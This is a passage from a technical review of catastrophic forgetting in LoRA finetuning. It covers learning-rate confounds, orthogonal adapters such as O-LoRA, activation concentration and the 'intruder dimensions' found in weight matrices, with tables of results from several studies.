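The learning rates probably explain much of the conflict. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full finetuning, but Pandey used the same rate for both. Three of the four tasks also have small training sets, and Pandey capped the fourth at 2,000 examples. LoRA may therefore have barely learned the tasks.

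The scores support this. Right after learning each task, full finetuning must have averaged 64.5 + ¾ × 19.9 = 79.4%, and LoRA only 59.5 + ¾ × 0.6 = 60.0%. Always giving the more common answer would score 52.7%, 68.4%, 69.1% and 50.9% on the four validation sets, or 60.3% on average. The LoRA models did no better than this on average, so they had almost nothing to forget. Pandey's repeat with RoBERTa has the same problem, since LoRA averaged about 60.6% there.

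When Pandey added two more tasks, LoRA lost about 36 to 37 points on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases. A model that switched from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" would drop 36.8 points, from 68.4% to 31.6%, so the loss could be a change in the default answer. Pandey's earlier result, that forgetting drops sharply once training freezes more than about 95% of the parameters, may also be partly due to those models learning little.

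Shuttleworth and colleagues avoided this problem, because their LoRA models learned the tasks. But they trained LoRA with learning rates about 2 to 120 times that of full finetuning, with the highest rates at the lowest ranks. On its first step, Adam changes each entry of B by about the learning rate η, so the Frobenius norm of the update is roughly proportional to η√r. Since η was proportional to 1/r, the first rank-1 update would have been about eight times as large as the first rank-64 update. High learning rates increased forgetting in their single-task experiment, and may also be why the low ranks did worst when they trained on several tasks in a row.

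Measured forgetting also depends on the classification head, the last layer, which turns the model's internal representation into an answer. Shuttleworth and colleagues retrained a head for each task before testing, so they measured whether the representation still contained what the task needs. If Pandey tested old tasks without retraining the head, a new head may have recovered some of the 19.9 points that full finetuning lost.

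### Larger models and other kinds of data

A learning rate that causes little forgetting after one round of finetuning may cause much more after eight. *GAIN* (2026) trained Mistral-7B, an open language model, on eight kinds of text in turn and measured perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts text less well. At a learning rate of 0.0003, LoRA caused almost no forgetting after one domain but an average of 10.2% after all eight. At 0.001, perplexity on the first domain was 31% below the original model's right after training on it and 44% above the original's at the end. *GAIN* concludes that the cause is structural and not a matter of tuning. This conclusion is too strong, because an even lower learning rate might have reduced the forgetting.

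Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, may also behave differently. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model trained this way with LoRA on several tasks in a row learned new tasks well and forgot little. The paper argues that LoRA has enough capacity to learn the tasks because an attempt gives only a little information through its reward, whereas a supervised example gives some at every step. A rank-32 adapter with about 100 million parameters can then easily absorb what 50,000 attempts teach. This argument does not explain why the model forgot little.

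Ahmad, Zheng and Cao (2026), in *On Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Decomposition-Based Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, chose learning rates more carefully. They trained image classifiers on birds, land use, natural scenes and sports, in that order. For each method, they chose the rate with the best average accuracy over the whole sequence, so the choice accounted for forgetting.

| Method | Forgetting, ViT-Base (points) | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting, ViT-Large (points) | Final accuracy (%) |
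|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 7.4 | 92.7 | 6.9 | 93.2 |
| LoRA (r = 8) | 14.9 | 86.8 | 2.3 | 96.7 |
| PiSSA (r = 8) | 20.9 | 81.3 | 23.4 | 80.7 |
| LoRETTA | 7.2 | 92.7 | 3.4 | 95.5 |
| WeGeFT | 7.5 | 92.3 | 2.9 | 96.0 |

LoRA forgot twice as much as full finetuning in the smaller model and a third as much in the larger one. In ViT-Base, LoRA's forgetting fell steadily as the rank rose, the opposite of what the null-space explanation predicts. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that a low rank forces the tasks to share a few directions, while full finetuning lets them use different ones. This explanation is like the rank-1 example, and would apply most strongly if all the tasks shared one adapter.

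That account does not explain why LoRA did so well at the same rank in ViT-Large. It also fits poorly with the results for LoRETTA, which builds its updates from chains of small tensors. In ViT-Base, LoRETTA trained 57,000 parameters, compared with 313,000 for LoRA, and forgot half as much. Ahmad and colleagues do not report the spread across repeated runs, and their list of settings omits α, so the scale γ may have changed with the rank.

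Higher ranks also scored better on longer sequences in *CLoRA* (2025), which trains a model to outline new kinds of object in stages. The scores were measured after the last stage, so they could reflect better learning, less forgetting, or both.

### The T5-large benchmark

Many papers on continual learning use a benchmark built around T5-large, an older language model. In the standard version, the model learns to classify encyclopedia entries, product reviews, questions and news articles, in three orders. A harder version has 15 tasks. The table gives the final accuracies that Lu and colleagues list, averaged over the orders.

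| Method | Four tasks (%) | Fifteen tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential full finetuning | 28.5 | 7.4 |
| One LoRA adapter throughout | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| A new LoRA adapter for each task, all active | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| CLoRA (Lu and colleagues) | 79.0 | 68.1 |
| A separate finetuned model for each task | 70.0 | 78.1 |
| Joint training on all tasks | 80.0 | 76.5 |

LoRA seems to beat full finetuning on four tasks and lose on fifteen, but neither comparison is reliable. Lu and colleagues' scores, apart from those for CLoRA (a method that penalises the adapter for responding to preset directions), match those published in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), so they are not a second measurement.

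The 28.5% for full finetuning is even older. Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues (2023) report the same scores for all three orders in *Progressive Prompts* and credit them to earlier work that used only 16 training examples per task. Wang and colleagues trained their LoRA models for one epoch in batches of 64, so 16 examples would have given them only one training step. Their LoRA models presumably saw far more data, which would make the comparison with 28.5% unfair.

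For another baseline, which replays old examples, Wang and colleagues report scores exactly 19.8 points higher than Razdaibiedina and colleagues do in each of the three orders. Scores for two more methods also differ by a constant amount, 9.7 points for one and 20.0 for the other. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce constant differences, so these baselines need an explanation before anyone relies on them.

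Forgetting alone cannot explain LoRA's 1.6% on fifteen tasks. In one task order the average was 0.6%, so the fifteen scores add up to about 9 points. The model therefore scored at most about 9% on the last task, Yahoo Answers, right after training on it, while random guessing among its ten categories would score 10%. Either training had broken down or the model was producing words that were not valid answers.

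The learning rate may be the cause. Wang and colleagues used 0.001 throughout. *Merge before Forget* (2025) tried three learning rates for a single adapter in Llama-2-7B-chat on the standard benchmark. The best was 0.0001, while 0.001 gave an average of 8.6%, with 0.0% in one task order.

Comparing one adapter trained throughout with a new adapter for each task is more useful, because both results come from Wang and colleagues' own runs with the same settings. New adapters raised accuracy from 43.7% to 66.4% on four tasks and from 1.6% to 61.2% on fifteen. They allow a higher total rank, but they also start differently. A new adapter starts with B at zero, so early changes to A have no effect, whereas an adapter carried over from an earlier task has a nonzero B, so changes to A alter the output immediately. The same learning rate could therefore do more damage when one adapter is trained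 throughout.

### Keeping adapters orthogonal

O-LoRA, Wang and colleagues' own method, adds a new adapter for each task, freezes the earlier ones, and penalises overlap between the new adapter and the old. With B as the output factor, the penalty for task t is a multiple of

‖B₁ᵀBₜ‖² + … + ‖Bₜ₋₁ᵀBₜ‖²,

where the norm is the Frobenius norm. It is zero when every column of the new B is perpendicular to every column of the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues assume that the earlier adapters capture the directions in which the old losses are sensitive. If so, a small update perpendicular to those directions should leave the old losses nearly unchanged.

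As written, this penalty restricts the directions in which the new adapter changes the output, but not the inputs to which it responds. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) also states it as a condition on the columns of B. Suppose an earlier adapter shifts the output for an old activation by (1, 0), and the new one shifts it by (0, 3). The shifts are perpendicular, but the new adapter still changes the old output a lot. Normally, the new adapter's A determines whether it ignores an old activation, and the penalty does not constrain A.

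Adapters for different tasks may well overlap on the input side. When *Merge before Forget* trained separate adapters on 15 tasks, the A matrices were much more alike across tasks than the B matrices. O-LoRA's success is therefore not evidence that a large null space protects old tasks.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the penalty raised accuracy by about 9 points on four tasks and 8 points on fifteen, compared with new adapters alone. It also reduced how much the hidden representations of old examples changed in T5-base, a smaller model. Rank made little difference in that model, with accuracies of 73.0% at rank 2 and 74.2% at rank 16.

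Wang and colleagues also measured general knowledge in LLaMA-7B, which they first trained to follow instructions. It then scored 37.5% on MMLU, where random guessing gives 25%. After training on four more tasks, it scored 23.3% with one adapter, 28.6% with new adapters and 33.6% with O-LoRA. On the four tasks themselves, it scored 46.7% with one adapter, 33.1% with new adapters and 76.8% with O-LoRA, so new adapters without the penalty did worse than a single adapter.

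These results do not show that orthogonality itself reduces forgetting. Halving Bₜ cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing any angle, so O-LoRA may reduce forgetting partly by making updates smaller. For the fifteen tasks, Wang and colleagues also set the penalty strength separately by task and order, from 0.02 to 5, but kept the learning rate at 0.001, which could favour O-LoRA over plain LoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared nine LoRA variants with plain LoRA on single tasks and found that their peak scores were within 1–2% of each other once each had a suitable learning rate.

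Strict separation also has a drawback when tasks are related, because directions useful for one may also be useful for another. In *Soft Orthogonal Low-Rank Adaptation for Knowledge Sharing*, Wang, Han and colleagues relax the constraint for this reason and report that stronger models have stronger connections between tasks.

### Does the angle between tasks predict forgetting?

Steele proposes a "geometric law" in which forgetting depends on the angle between tasks and hardly at all on rank. Each task has a gradient subspace, the space spanned by the gradients of its loss during training. If θ is the smallest angle between a direction in one task's subspace and a direction in the other's, the law is

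forgetting = a(1 − cos²θ) + c,

where a and c are constants fitted to data. On synthetic tasks, Steele finds a = 1.93 and c = −0.07. Since a is positive, the formula predicts almost no forgetting when the subspaces share a direction and the most when they are orthogonal.

Both the theory behind O-LoRA and Steele's own first-order argument suggest the opposite. Let g be the gradient of the old task's loss and Δ the change in the weights from the new task. The old loss then rises by about gᵀΔ plus a second-order term. Steele bounds the first term by ‖g‖‖Δ‖cos θ, which is zero at a right angle. The proof then replaces this with a bound that increases with 1 − cos²θ and so is largest at a right angle. That step does not follow, because at θ = 0 the first bound is at its largest while the second has shrunk to c.

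Steele acknowledges the puzzle and says the sign comes from the experiments, in which tasks that differed more were also easier to forget. On that reading, the formula describes a correlation and is no reason to expect that bringing two tasks' gradients closer together would reduce forgetting.

Even the correlation is uncertain in real models. It was 0.994 on the synthetic tasks but −0.507 across pairs of image tasks. Steele attributes the negative correlation to differences in task difficulty and reports a positive correlation of 0.525 in a layer-by-layer analysis. The image-task and layer-by-layer figures come from only 8 to 10 pairs of tasks, and Steele notes that with eight pairs, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9.

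The evidence that rank has little effect on forgetting is also limited. Forgetting varied by less than 1% across ranks 1 to 32 on synthetic tasks, but the experiments on real tasks used only three ranks.

| Rank | Forgetting, images (points) | Forgetting, language (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| 8 | 13.5 | 11.1 |
| 16 | 12.7 | 10.8 |

Steele calls these results approximately rank-invariant, though forgetting on images rose by more than half between rank 4 and rank 8. Because α stayed at 16, γ fell from 4 to 1 as the rank rose, assuming the usual scaling, and this could hide an effect of rank. Steele acknowledges that the image results do not rule out a moderate effect.

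Steele also compared O-LoRA with ordinary LoRA on the image tasks and found no significant difference in forgetting (12.9 versus 13.5 points). But O-LoRA's penalty barely changed the average angle between tasks, which was about 60° with either method, so the comparison cannot show whether a larger angle would help or hurt.

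## Measurements of weights and layer outputs after LoRA training

Finetuning experiments show how much a model forgot, but not which property of the update caused the forgetting. To find out, researchers can measure how much the update changes each layer's output or how it alters the singular vectors of the weight matrices.

### Output change in Llama-2-7B

Lu and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-7B on about 170,000 common-sense questions with LoRA at ranks 32, 16 and 8. They ran 100 texts through the models, recorded the input x to every adapted matrix, and computed ‖ΔWx‖/‖x‖, the length of the output change divided by the length of the input. The table gives this ratio averaged over all tokens and matrices, and the average spectral norm of the updates. BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro are collections of difficult questions on many subjects, which the finetuning data did not cover.

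| Rank | Spectral norm | Output change | Output change ÷ norm | New tasks (%) | BIG-Bench Hard (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | – | – | – | – | 34.91 | 18.56 |
| 32 | 22.63 | 0.79 | 0.035 | 79.9 | 26.69 | 14.46 |
| 16 | 12.70 | 1.03 | 0.081 | 79.8 | 26.73 | 11.54 |
| 8 | 6.45 | 0.95 | 0.147 | 78.8 | 26.90 | 14.58 |

The norm roughly halved each time the rank halved, but the output change did not fall. The original weights give ‖Wx‖/‖x‖ = 2.42, so the updates added vectors 33% to 43% as long as the original outputs. On BIG-Bench Hard, the models lost about 8 points at every rank, with scores differing by only 0.2. On MMLU-Pro, rank 16 did worst, while ranks 32 and 8 were almost equal.

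Dividing the output change by the norm of the update suggests why the smaller updates changed the outputs as much as the larger ones. This ratio would be 1 if every input lay along the direction to which its update responds most strongly. It rose from 0.035 at rank 32 to 0.147 at rank 8, so the smaller updates seem to have been about four times as well aligned with the inputs.

This is a ratio of averages, so it is only a rough guide. Suppose one matrix has an update of norm 40 and an output change of 0.4, and another has an update of norm 5 and an output change of 1. Their ratios are 0.01 and 0.2, which average 0.105, but dividing the average output change by the average norm gives 0.031. A few matrices with very large norms could therefore have lowered the figure for rank 32. The spectral norm also measures only the strongest of the 32 directions.

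A comparison with random inputs avoids the first problem. The Frobenius norm of a rank-r update is at most √r times its spectral norm, so by the formula for random directions, the average output change for random inputs is at most √(r/k) times the spectral norm. This limit still holds after averaging over matrices. At width 4096, the limits are 2.00, 0.79 and 0.29 for ranks 32, 16 and 8. The measured output change was more than three times the limit at rank 8, where it was 0.95, and 1.3 times the limit at rank 16. At rank 32 it was below the limit, so this test provides no evidence about alignment at that rank.

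Lu and colleagues do not specify which test set the 100 texts came from. If they were common-sense questions, training should produce good alignment, and the output change reflects learning as much as forgetting. The benchmark scores are better evidence about old abilities, and they also contain no evidence that a lower rank protected the model. Two other methods in the same study, an L2 penalty and CLoRA, kept the output change to 0.36 or less and lost fewer points on BIG-Bench Hard, which is some evidence that output change matters.

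### How concentrated the activations are

An update can easily align with activations that mostly point the same way. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured activations halfway through ten language models. One direction accounted for 70% of the variance in Gemma-2-9B, 97% in Llama-3.1-8B and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

The top direction's share is so large because of massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. In a 500-token text, one vector 100 times as long as the others would account for 95% of the total squared length. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token, the top direction's share fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

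These figures overstate how concentrated the inputs to most LoRA updates are. They describe the residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its outputs. Before the stream reaches the query, key and value matrices, a normalisation step rescales each token's vector to roughly the same length, so the very long vector counts as only one of 500. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, the top direction's share was only about 6% after the final normalisation.

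Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, measured the stable rank of the activations that enter the weight matrices. The stable rank is the total squared length of the activations divided by their squared length along the strongest direction. If it is 3, the strongest direction holds a third of the total squared length. Unlike the variance, the stable rank includes the mean activation, as the matrix C does.

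In a small GPT-style model, the stable rank of both the normalised vectors and the feedforward activations stayed low throughout pretraining. The feedforward activations have 3,072 coordinates, so their stable rank could have been as high as 3,072.

If the stable rank is 3, for example, a rank-1 update of norm 1 along the strongest input direction changes the output by 0.58 times the typical input length. The same size of update along a random direction in 3,072 dimensions changes it by only 0.018 times that length. The first change is 32 times as large, even though each update has no effect on inputs in a 3,071-dimensional subspace.

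It is unclear how far this applies to newer models. Functions such as ReLU never output negative numbers, so their outputs share a positive mean, which causes much of the concentration. Llama's feedforward layers multiply two transformed copies of the input, a design called gating. When Davis and Drusvyatskiy tested gating with random weights, the mean nearly vanished and the stable rank grew with the layer's width.

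Activations also differ among large models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of models like Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two directions capture 50% to 90% of the variance, while the group that includes Llama-3-8B requires hundreds.

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports the effective rank of activations in Llama-3.1-8B, a count of directions that also gives weight to the weaker ones. With outlier tokens removed, the effective rank was about 90% of the full width for the residual stream and 60% for attention outputs. A high effective rank is compatible with a low stable rank, because activations can have a third of their squared length along one direction and the rest spread over thousands.

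The directions also depend on the text. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found that 256 directions captured 74.5% of the variance in GPT-2's activations on web text. (Delisle and Tan's 97% for a single direction in GPT-2 probably reflects a different treatment of outlier tokens.) Sorting the activations into 256 clusters and using 16 directions for each cluster captured 84.0%. Capturing 90% of the variance took 14 directions for prompts about time and 33 for prompts about places. A LoRA update could therefore overlap heavily with old inputs on one topic and hardly at all with those on another, and an average over all text would not show this difference.

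### How many directions the updates use

The nominal rank can also overstate how many directions an update responds to. Steele found that the effective rank of LoRA gradients stayed near 1 whatever the nominal rank, and used this to explain why forgetting varied so little between ranks 1 and 32. If every update works mainly through one direction, raising the nominal rank has little effect. But successive gradients can point in different directions, so their sum can have a much higher effective rank than any one of them.

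Shuttleworth and colleagues measured the effective rank of the weight updates in RoBERTa-base after training on MNLI. Under full finetuning, it was consistently above 400. Under LoRA, it depended on the scale as well as the nominal rank. At r = 768, it was above 100 with α = 2r but below 50 with α = 8.

RoBERTa-base has width 768, so a rank-768 update to a 768 × 768 matrix has no null space. With α = 8, most of the update's strength was still concentrated in a small fraction of the directions. This concentration did not protect the models from forgetting, and they forgot much more with α = 8 than with α = 2r.

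### Intruder dimensions

Concentrated updates can also change the structure of the weight matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared weight matrices before and after finetuning and found strong singular vectors that resembled none of the original ones, which they named intruder dimensions. Their detection algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the singular value decompositions of W and of W + ΔW.
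2. Take the ten output directions of W + ΔW with the largest singular values.
3. Compute the cosine between each of these and every output direction of W. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular.
4. Count the directions whose highest cosine is below a chosen limit, such as 0.5.

They add up the counts over all the model's matrices. An intruder can be an output that the layer could already produce. In 768 dimensions, a vector that mixes all the original directions equally has a cosine of 0.036 with each of them, so it counts as an intruder even though the original directions span the whole space.

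A simple way to create an intruder dimension is to add a rank-1 matrix with random directions and a singular value larger than any in W. The random output direction is nearly perpendicular to all the original ones and becomes the strongest direction of the new matrix. In real LoRA training, intruder dimensions form gradually, and they move up the ranking of singular values as their own singular values grow over many steps.

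In Llama-2-7B, intruders appeared at LoRA ranks up to at least 256, but the model trained on maths had none at rank 2048. RoBERTa-base consistently had them at ranks up to 16. Fully finetuned models almost never had intruders among their ten strongest directions, even with cosine limits as loose as 0.6 to 0.9. The one exception to this contrast was in Llama-2 models trained on code, where full finetuning and LoRA produced similar numbers of intruders when Shuttleworth and colleagues also examined weaker directions.

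Training both factors seems to contribute to the intruders. Freezing A at a random matrix with all singular values equal to 1 and training only B produced far fewer strong intruders. One explanation is that multiplying two trained matrices exaggerates the differences between their singular values, so that a few directions dominate. The random seed made little difference, but more training data produced more intruders, up to a point.

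### Does removing intruders reduce forgetting?

The number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.971 with forgetting across rank-8 RoBERTa checkpoints trained on MNLI at several learning rates. For the Llama-2-7B checkpoints, the correlation was 0.59. The number of intruders was not significantly correlated with accuracy on the new task in either group.

These correlations do not show that intruders cause forgetting, because higher learning rates and longer training increase both. The samples are also small. The reported significance levels imply about 15 checkpoints for RoBERTa and 30 for Llama, many of them from the same runs.

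Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore changed the intruders directly. In each matrix that had one, they took the strongest intruder, with singular value σᵢ, output direction uᵢ and input direction vᵢ, and multiplied its singular value by λ:

W + ΔW + (λ − 1)σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ.

Setting λ = 1 changes nothing, and setting λ = 0 removes the intruder. The table gives the percentage change in new-task accuracy and in forgetting for Llama-2-7B, where forgetting is the rise in loss on text similar to the pretraining data.

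| Data | Rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 16 | −15.0% | −46.5% | −2.7% | −28.2% |
| Maths | 64 | −5.8% | −29.1% | +0.3% | −14.2% |
| Maths | 256 | −0.1% | −33.3% | +0.5% | −15.5% |
| Code | 16 | −1.6% | −37.5% | −0.1% | −13.2% |
| Code | 64 | −5.0% | −12.7% | +0.3% | −4.3% |
| Code | 256 | −4.3% | −12.8% | −0.9% | −7.0% |

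On maths at rank 256, forgetting fell by a third and accuracy by only 0.1%, but this result was not typical. With the same λ at rank 16, the model lost 15% of its accuracy on maths. Gentler scaling gave more consistent results. At λ = 0.7, forgetting fell by 4% to 28% and accuracy never fell by more than 2.7%.

In RoBERTa, scaling down original singular vectors whose singular values were close to the intruder's increased forgetting, so weakening an arbitrary strong part of the matrix does not reduce forgetting. But an intruder comes mostly from ΔW, so shrinking it also undoes part of the finetuning, and shrinking the whole update might reduce forgetting just as well. A fairer control would scale down all of ΔW until new-task accuracy matched that of the model with the shrunken intruder, then compare forgetting.

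### Output directions and input directions

The detection algorithm compares the output directions of the two matrices, but the null space of an update consists of input directions, so counting intruders does not show which inputs the update maps to zero. For example, two updates could add the same new output direction with equal strength, one for old activations and the other only for inputs perpendicular to them. The algorithm would find an intruder in both cases, but the second update would leave the layer's outputs for old activations unchanged.

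The algorithm can also miss a large change. Suppose W has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and ΔW has rows (0, 5) and (0, 0). The output for the input (0, 1) moves from (0, 1) to (5, 1), but the strongest output direction moves from (1, 0) to about (0.99, 0.15), a cosine of 0.99. The strongest input direction turns by 60°, from (1, 0) to about (0.50, 0.86).

The scaling experiment does give indirect evidence about inputs. Changing λ alters a layer's output for x by (λ − 1)σᵢ(vᵢᵀx)uᵢ, which is zero if x is perpendicular to vᵢ. If every old activation were perpendicular to vᵢ in every scaled matrix, the loss on old text could not have changed. The loss fell, so at least some old activations must have a component along an intruder's vᵢ. Measuring vᵢᵀCvᵢ would show how large these components are.

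*VeFA* (2025) raises a different objection to comparing singular vectors. Finetuning can reorder the singular values, which lowers the cosine between vectors in the same position even if the model has forgotten nothing. The intruder algorithm avoids this problem because it compares each new vector with all the old ones, but it may have a related problem when several singular values are nearly equal. A small update can then mix their vectors thoroughly. An equal mixture of five original directions has a cosine of 0.45 with each, so it would count as an intruder at a threshold of 0.5.

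The intruder results also seem to conflict with *OPLoRA* (2025). That paper measures the share of ΔW that lies within the strongest output directions of W, and treats a high share as a risk to old knowledge and a low share as safer. The intruder results suggest that the danger comes from strong new directions outside that space. Both could be right, since an update can damage a model by cancelling old outputs or by adding new ones to them. But neither measure includes the activations, so neither shows whether an update changes the layer's outputs on old inputs.

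### When an update becomes strong enough to create an intruder

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculate how strong an update must be to create an intruder, using only the singular values of W. They start with a rank-1 update θuvᵀ whose directions u and v are random relative to the singular vectors of W. For a square W with singular values s₁ ≥ … ≥ sₙ, the strongest singular value z of the updated matrix then satisfies, to a good approximation,

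φ(z) = 1/θ, where φ(z) = (1/n) [z/(z² − s₁²) + … + z/(z² − sₙ²)].

For z above s₁, φ falls as z rises, so a stronger update gives a larger new singular value. The critical strength is the θ at which z clearly separates from s₁:

θ̄ = 1/φ(z₀), with z₀ slightly above s₁.

For a large square matrix W of independent random numbers, scaled so that s₁ = 2, the critical strength is 1. The earlier rule of thumb, that the update must exceed s₁, is too strict in this case. The update only has to exceed half of s₁, because W adds to its effect. At θ = 2, the new singular value is 2.5.

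For a trained LoRA update, they divide θ̄ by the largest singular value of ΔW to get the factor by which the update would have to be multiplied to create an intruder. If the factor is below 1, the adapter should already have created one in that matrix. For example, if θ̄ is 6 and the largest singular value is 3, the factor is 2, so doubling the update would bring it to the threshold.

The formula has no parameters fitted to data, but it depends on the choice of z₀, which cannot equal s₁ because φ is infinite there and the threshold would be zero. Moving z₀ from 0.01% to 3% above s₁ changed the predicted threshold by a median factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in five of the seven models they tested, and by more in the other two. These changes are at least as large as the factor of two within which they count a prediction as correct.

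### Testing the threshold

Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters of rank 16 or 256. The seven base models included Qwen, Llama and Mistral, as well as Mamba, a language model without attention. For each adapted matrix, they multiplied the trained update by each of 25 factors spanning a hundredfold range and recorded the first factor at which the algorithm found an intruder. This gave 9,840 layer scans. The table compares several ways of predicting the measured threshold, with accuracies averaged over adapters.

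| Prediction | Within a factor of two (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The formula | 82 | 0.66 |
| The update must exceed s₁ | 71 | 0.72 |
| The adapter's own median measured threshold | 83 | None |
| Mean of two versions of the formula | 98 | 0.83 |

The third row isn't a prediction, because it uses the measured thresholds. It shows that thresholds within one adapter are similar enough that a single number fits them as well as the formula does. The simple rule in the second row ranked the matrices slightly better than the formula but predicted the threshold values less accurately.

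The last row is the geometric mean of the formula's prediction and the prediction of a version that ignores isolated large singular values of W. Xie and Alanwar chose this mean using their own adapters, which could make it look more accurate than it is. But on six adapters trained and published by others, it was within a factor of two for 99.7% of matrices. Both versions use only the singular values of W and the strength of the update, so this is good evidence that the spectrum largely determines when intruders form.

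Random directions would need 1.2 to 1.5 times the strength of trained updates to create intruders. The trained update's overlap with the singular vectors of W and its several strong directions together explained most of the difference.

The fraction of matrices with intruders varied widely between models. In rank-256 adapters trained with the same recipe, it was 0% for OLMo-2, 8% to 17% for Qwen and Llama, and 91% for Mistral. Raising the rank from 8 to 256 in Mistral increased the fraction from 49% to 91%. At rank 256, raising the learning rate from 0.000025 to 0.0008 increased it from 0% to 100%.

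Rank had the opposite effect here from the one Shuttleworth and colleagues found in RoBERTa, where intruders became rare at high rank. The learning rate could explain the difference, because Shuttleworth and colleagues lowered it proportionally as the rank rose, while Xie and Alanwar kept it fixed when comparing ranks. Intruders can therefore appear at high rank, and choosing a low rank doesn't reliably prevent them.

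### Why full finetuning creates few intruders

Xie and Alanwar also fully finetuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data for the same number of steps. The updates spread over about 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama, measured as the number of equally strong directions that would give the same concentration. Outside the leading directions of W, the strongest part of the update reached a median of 0.5% of the threshold in Qwen and 0.8% in Llama, and no matrix reached its threshold.

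They attribute the difference from LoRA to this spread, but the spread cannot explain the whole gap. If an update spread over 385 directions were concentrated in one, with the same Frobenius norm, its largest singular value would grow by a factor of at most √385, or about 20. That would bring the Qwen update to roughly 10% of the threshold and, by the same calculation, the Llama update to about 15%. So the full-finetuning updates were probably small as well as spread out, unless a large part of them lay along the leading directions of W, which this measurement leaves out. A higher learning rate would bring full finetuning closer to the threshold.

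### Does crossing the threshold cause the forgetting?

Scaling up an adapter eventually ruins the model, and the threshold helps predict when. Xie and Alanwar multiplied whole adapters by different factors and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. With a rank-256 Llama adapter, perplexity was 7.2 at the trained strength, 13.7 at twice that strength and 15,562 at four times. With a rank-16 Qwen adapter, it rose only from 6.7 to 7.8 over the same range.

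They defined the breaking point as the strength at which perplexity was 50% higher than the original model's. Across 16 adapters, the breaking point had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the median intruder threshold. However, a stronger update also changes the output more for every input outside its null space, so adapters with larger updates would reach both the threshold and the breaking point earlier even if intruders themselves did no damage.

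To separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the size of the change, they scaled up only the matrices above the threshold, or only those below it, while matching the total Frobenius norm of the change. In Mistral, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they scaled up the matrices above the threshold and to 39 when they scaled up those below it, a ratio of 240. In Qwen, the rises were 4.20 and 2.69, a ratio of about 1.6, and in Llama the ratio was about 1.5.

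The figure of 240 exaggerates the difference because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. The loss rose by about 7.6 in one case and 2.1 in the other, a ratio of 3.6. The two groups of matrices also differed greatly in size. Each Mistral adapter covers 224 matrices, and 221 of them were above the threshold, so the test compared changing almost all of them with changing three. In Qwen, where the groups had 143 and 53 matrices, the difference in damage was much smaller. These results are consistent with extra damage above the threshold, but they don't separate it from the effect of changing more matrices.

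A practical test gave similar results. Xie and Alanwar used the thresholds to set a maximum scale for each matrix, so that the strongest part of its update would end training at 70% of the critical strength. This cut forgetting by 62% in the rank-256 Mistral adapter. They also tried a single smaller scale for all matrices, with the same average strength, and the original scale with half the learning rate.

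| Rank-256 Mistral adapter | Rise in Wikipedia perplexity | Maths, GSM8K (%) | Old task, HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 4.71 | 64.6 | 53.4 |
| Maximum scale for each matrix | 1.77 | 66.0–68.4 | 57.8–58.5 |
| Half the learning rate | 1.12 | 68.8 | 59.0 |

The ranges in the second row cover the variants whose scales came from the thresholds. The original model scored 62.6% on HellaSwag. The single smaller scale did about as well as the separate limits, except that perplexity was 16% better with the separate limits. Halving the learning rate reduced forgetting the most and gave the best scores on both benchmarks. Knowing which matrices were above the threshold therefore added little in this test. The thresholds may still help to choose an overall scale before training, without several trial runs.

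Halving the learning rate also cut the fraction of Mistral matrices above the threshold from 91% to 27%, so those results could reflect fewer intruders as well as smaller updates. Qwen helps to separate the two, because most of its matrices were already below the threshold. Halving the learning rate for Qwen cut the rise in perplexity by 60%, from 0.35 to 0.14, while GSM8K accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 83.0%. Smaller updates evidently reduced forgetting even where few matrices had intruders to remove. Xie and Alanwar nevertheless conclude that halving the learning rate "buys nothing" on Qwen, since forgetting was low to begin with.

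## Methods that choose which directions the update ignores

The rank of an update determines the dimension of its null space but not which directions the null space contains. If the choice of directions affects forgetting, aligning the null space with the old activations should reduce forgetting without lowering the rank. Several LoRA variants try this, choosing the directions to protect at random, from the weight matrix, or from activations recorded on old data. Each variant also tests whether the choice of directions matters, but the test is confounded if the variant makes the update smaller too, since smaller updates reduce forgetting on their own.

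### Random directions

CLoRA, the method of Lu and colleagues, draws two random matrices, P and Q, for each adapted weight matrix before training. P holds m perpendicular directions in the input space, and Q holds m in the output space. (Lu and colleagues call this number k, which is the input width in this report's notation.) Training then adds a penalty to the loss:

‖AP‖² + ‖BᵀQ‖²,

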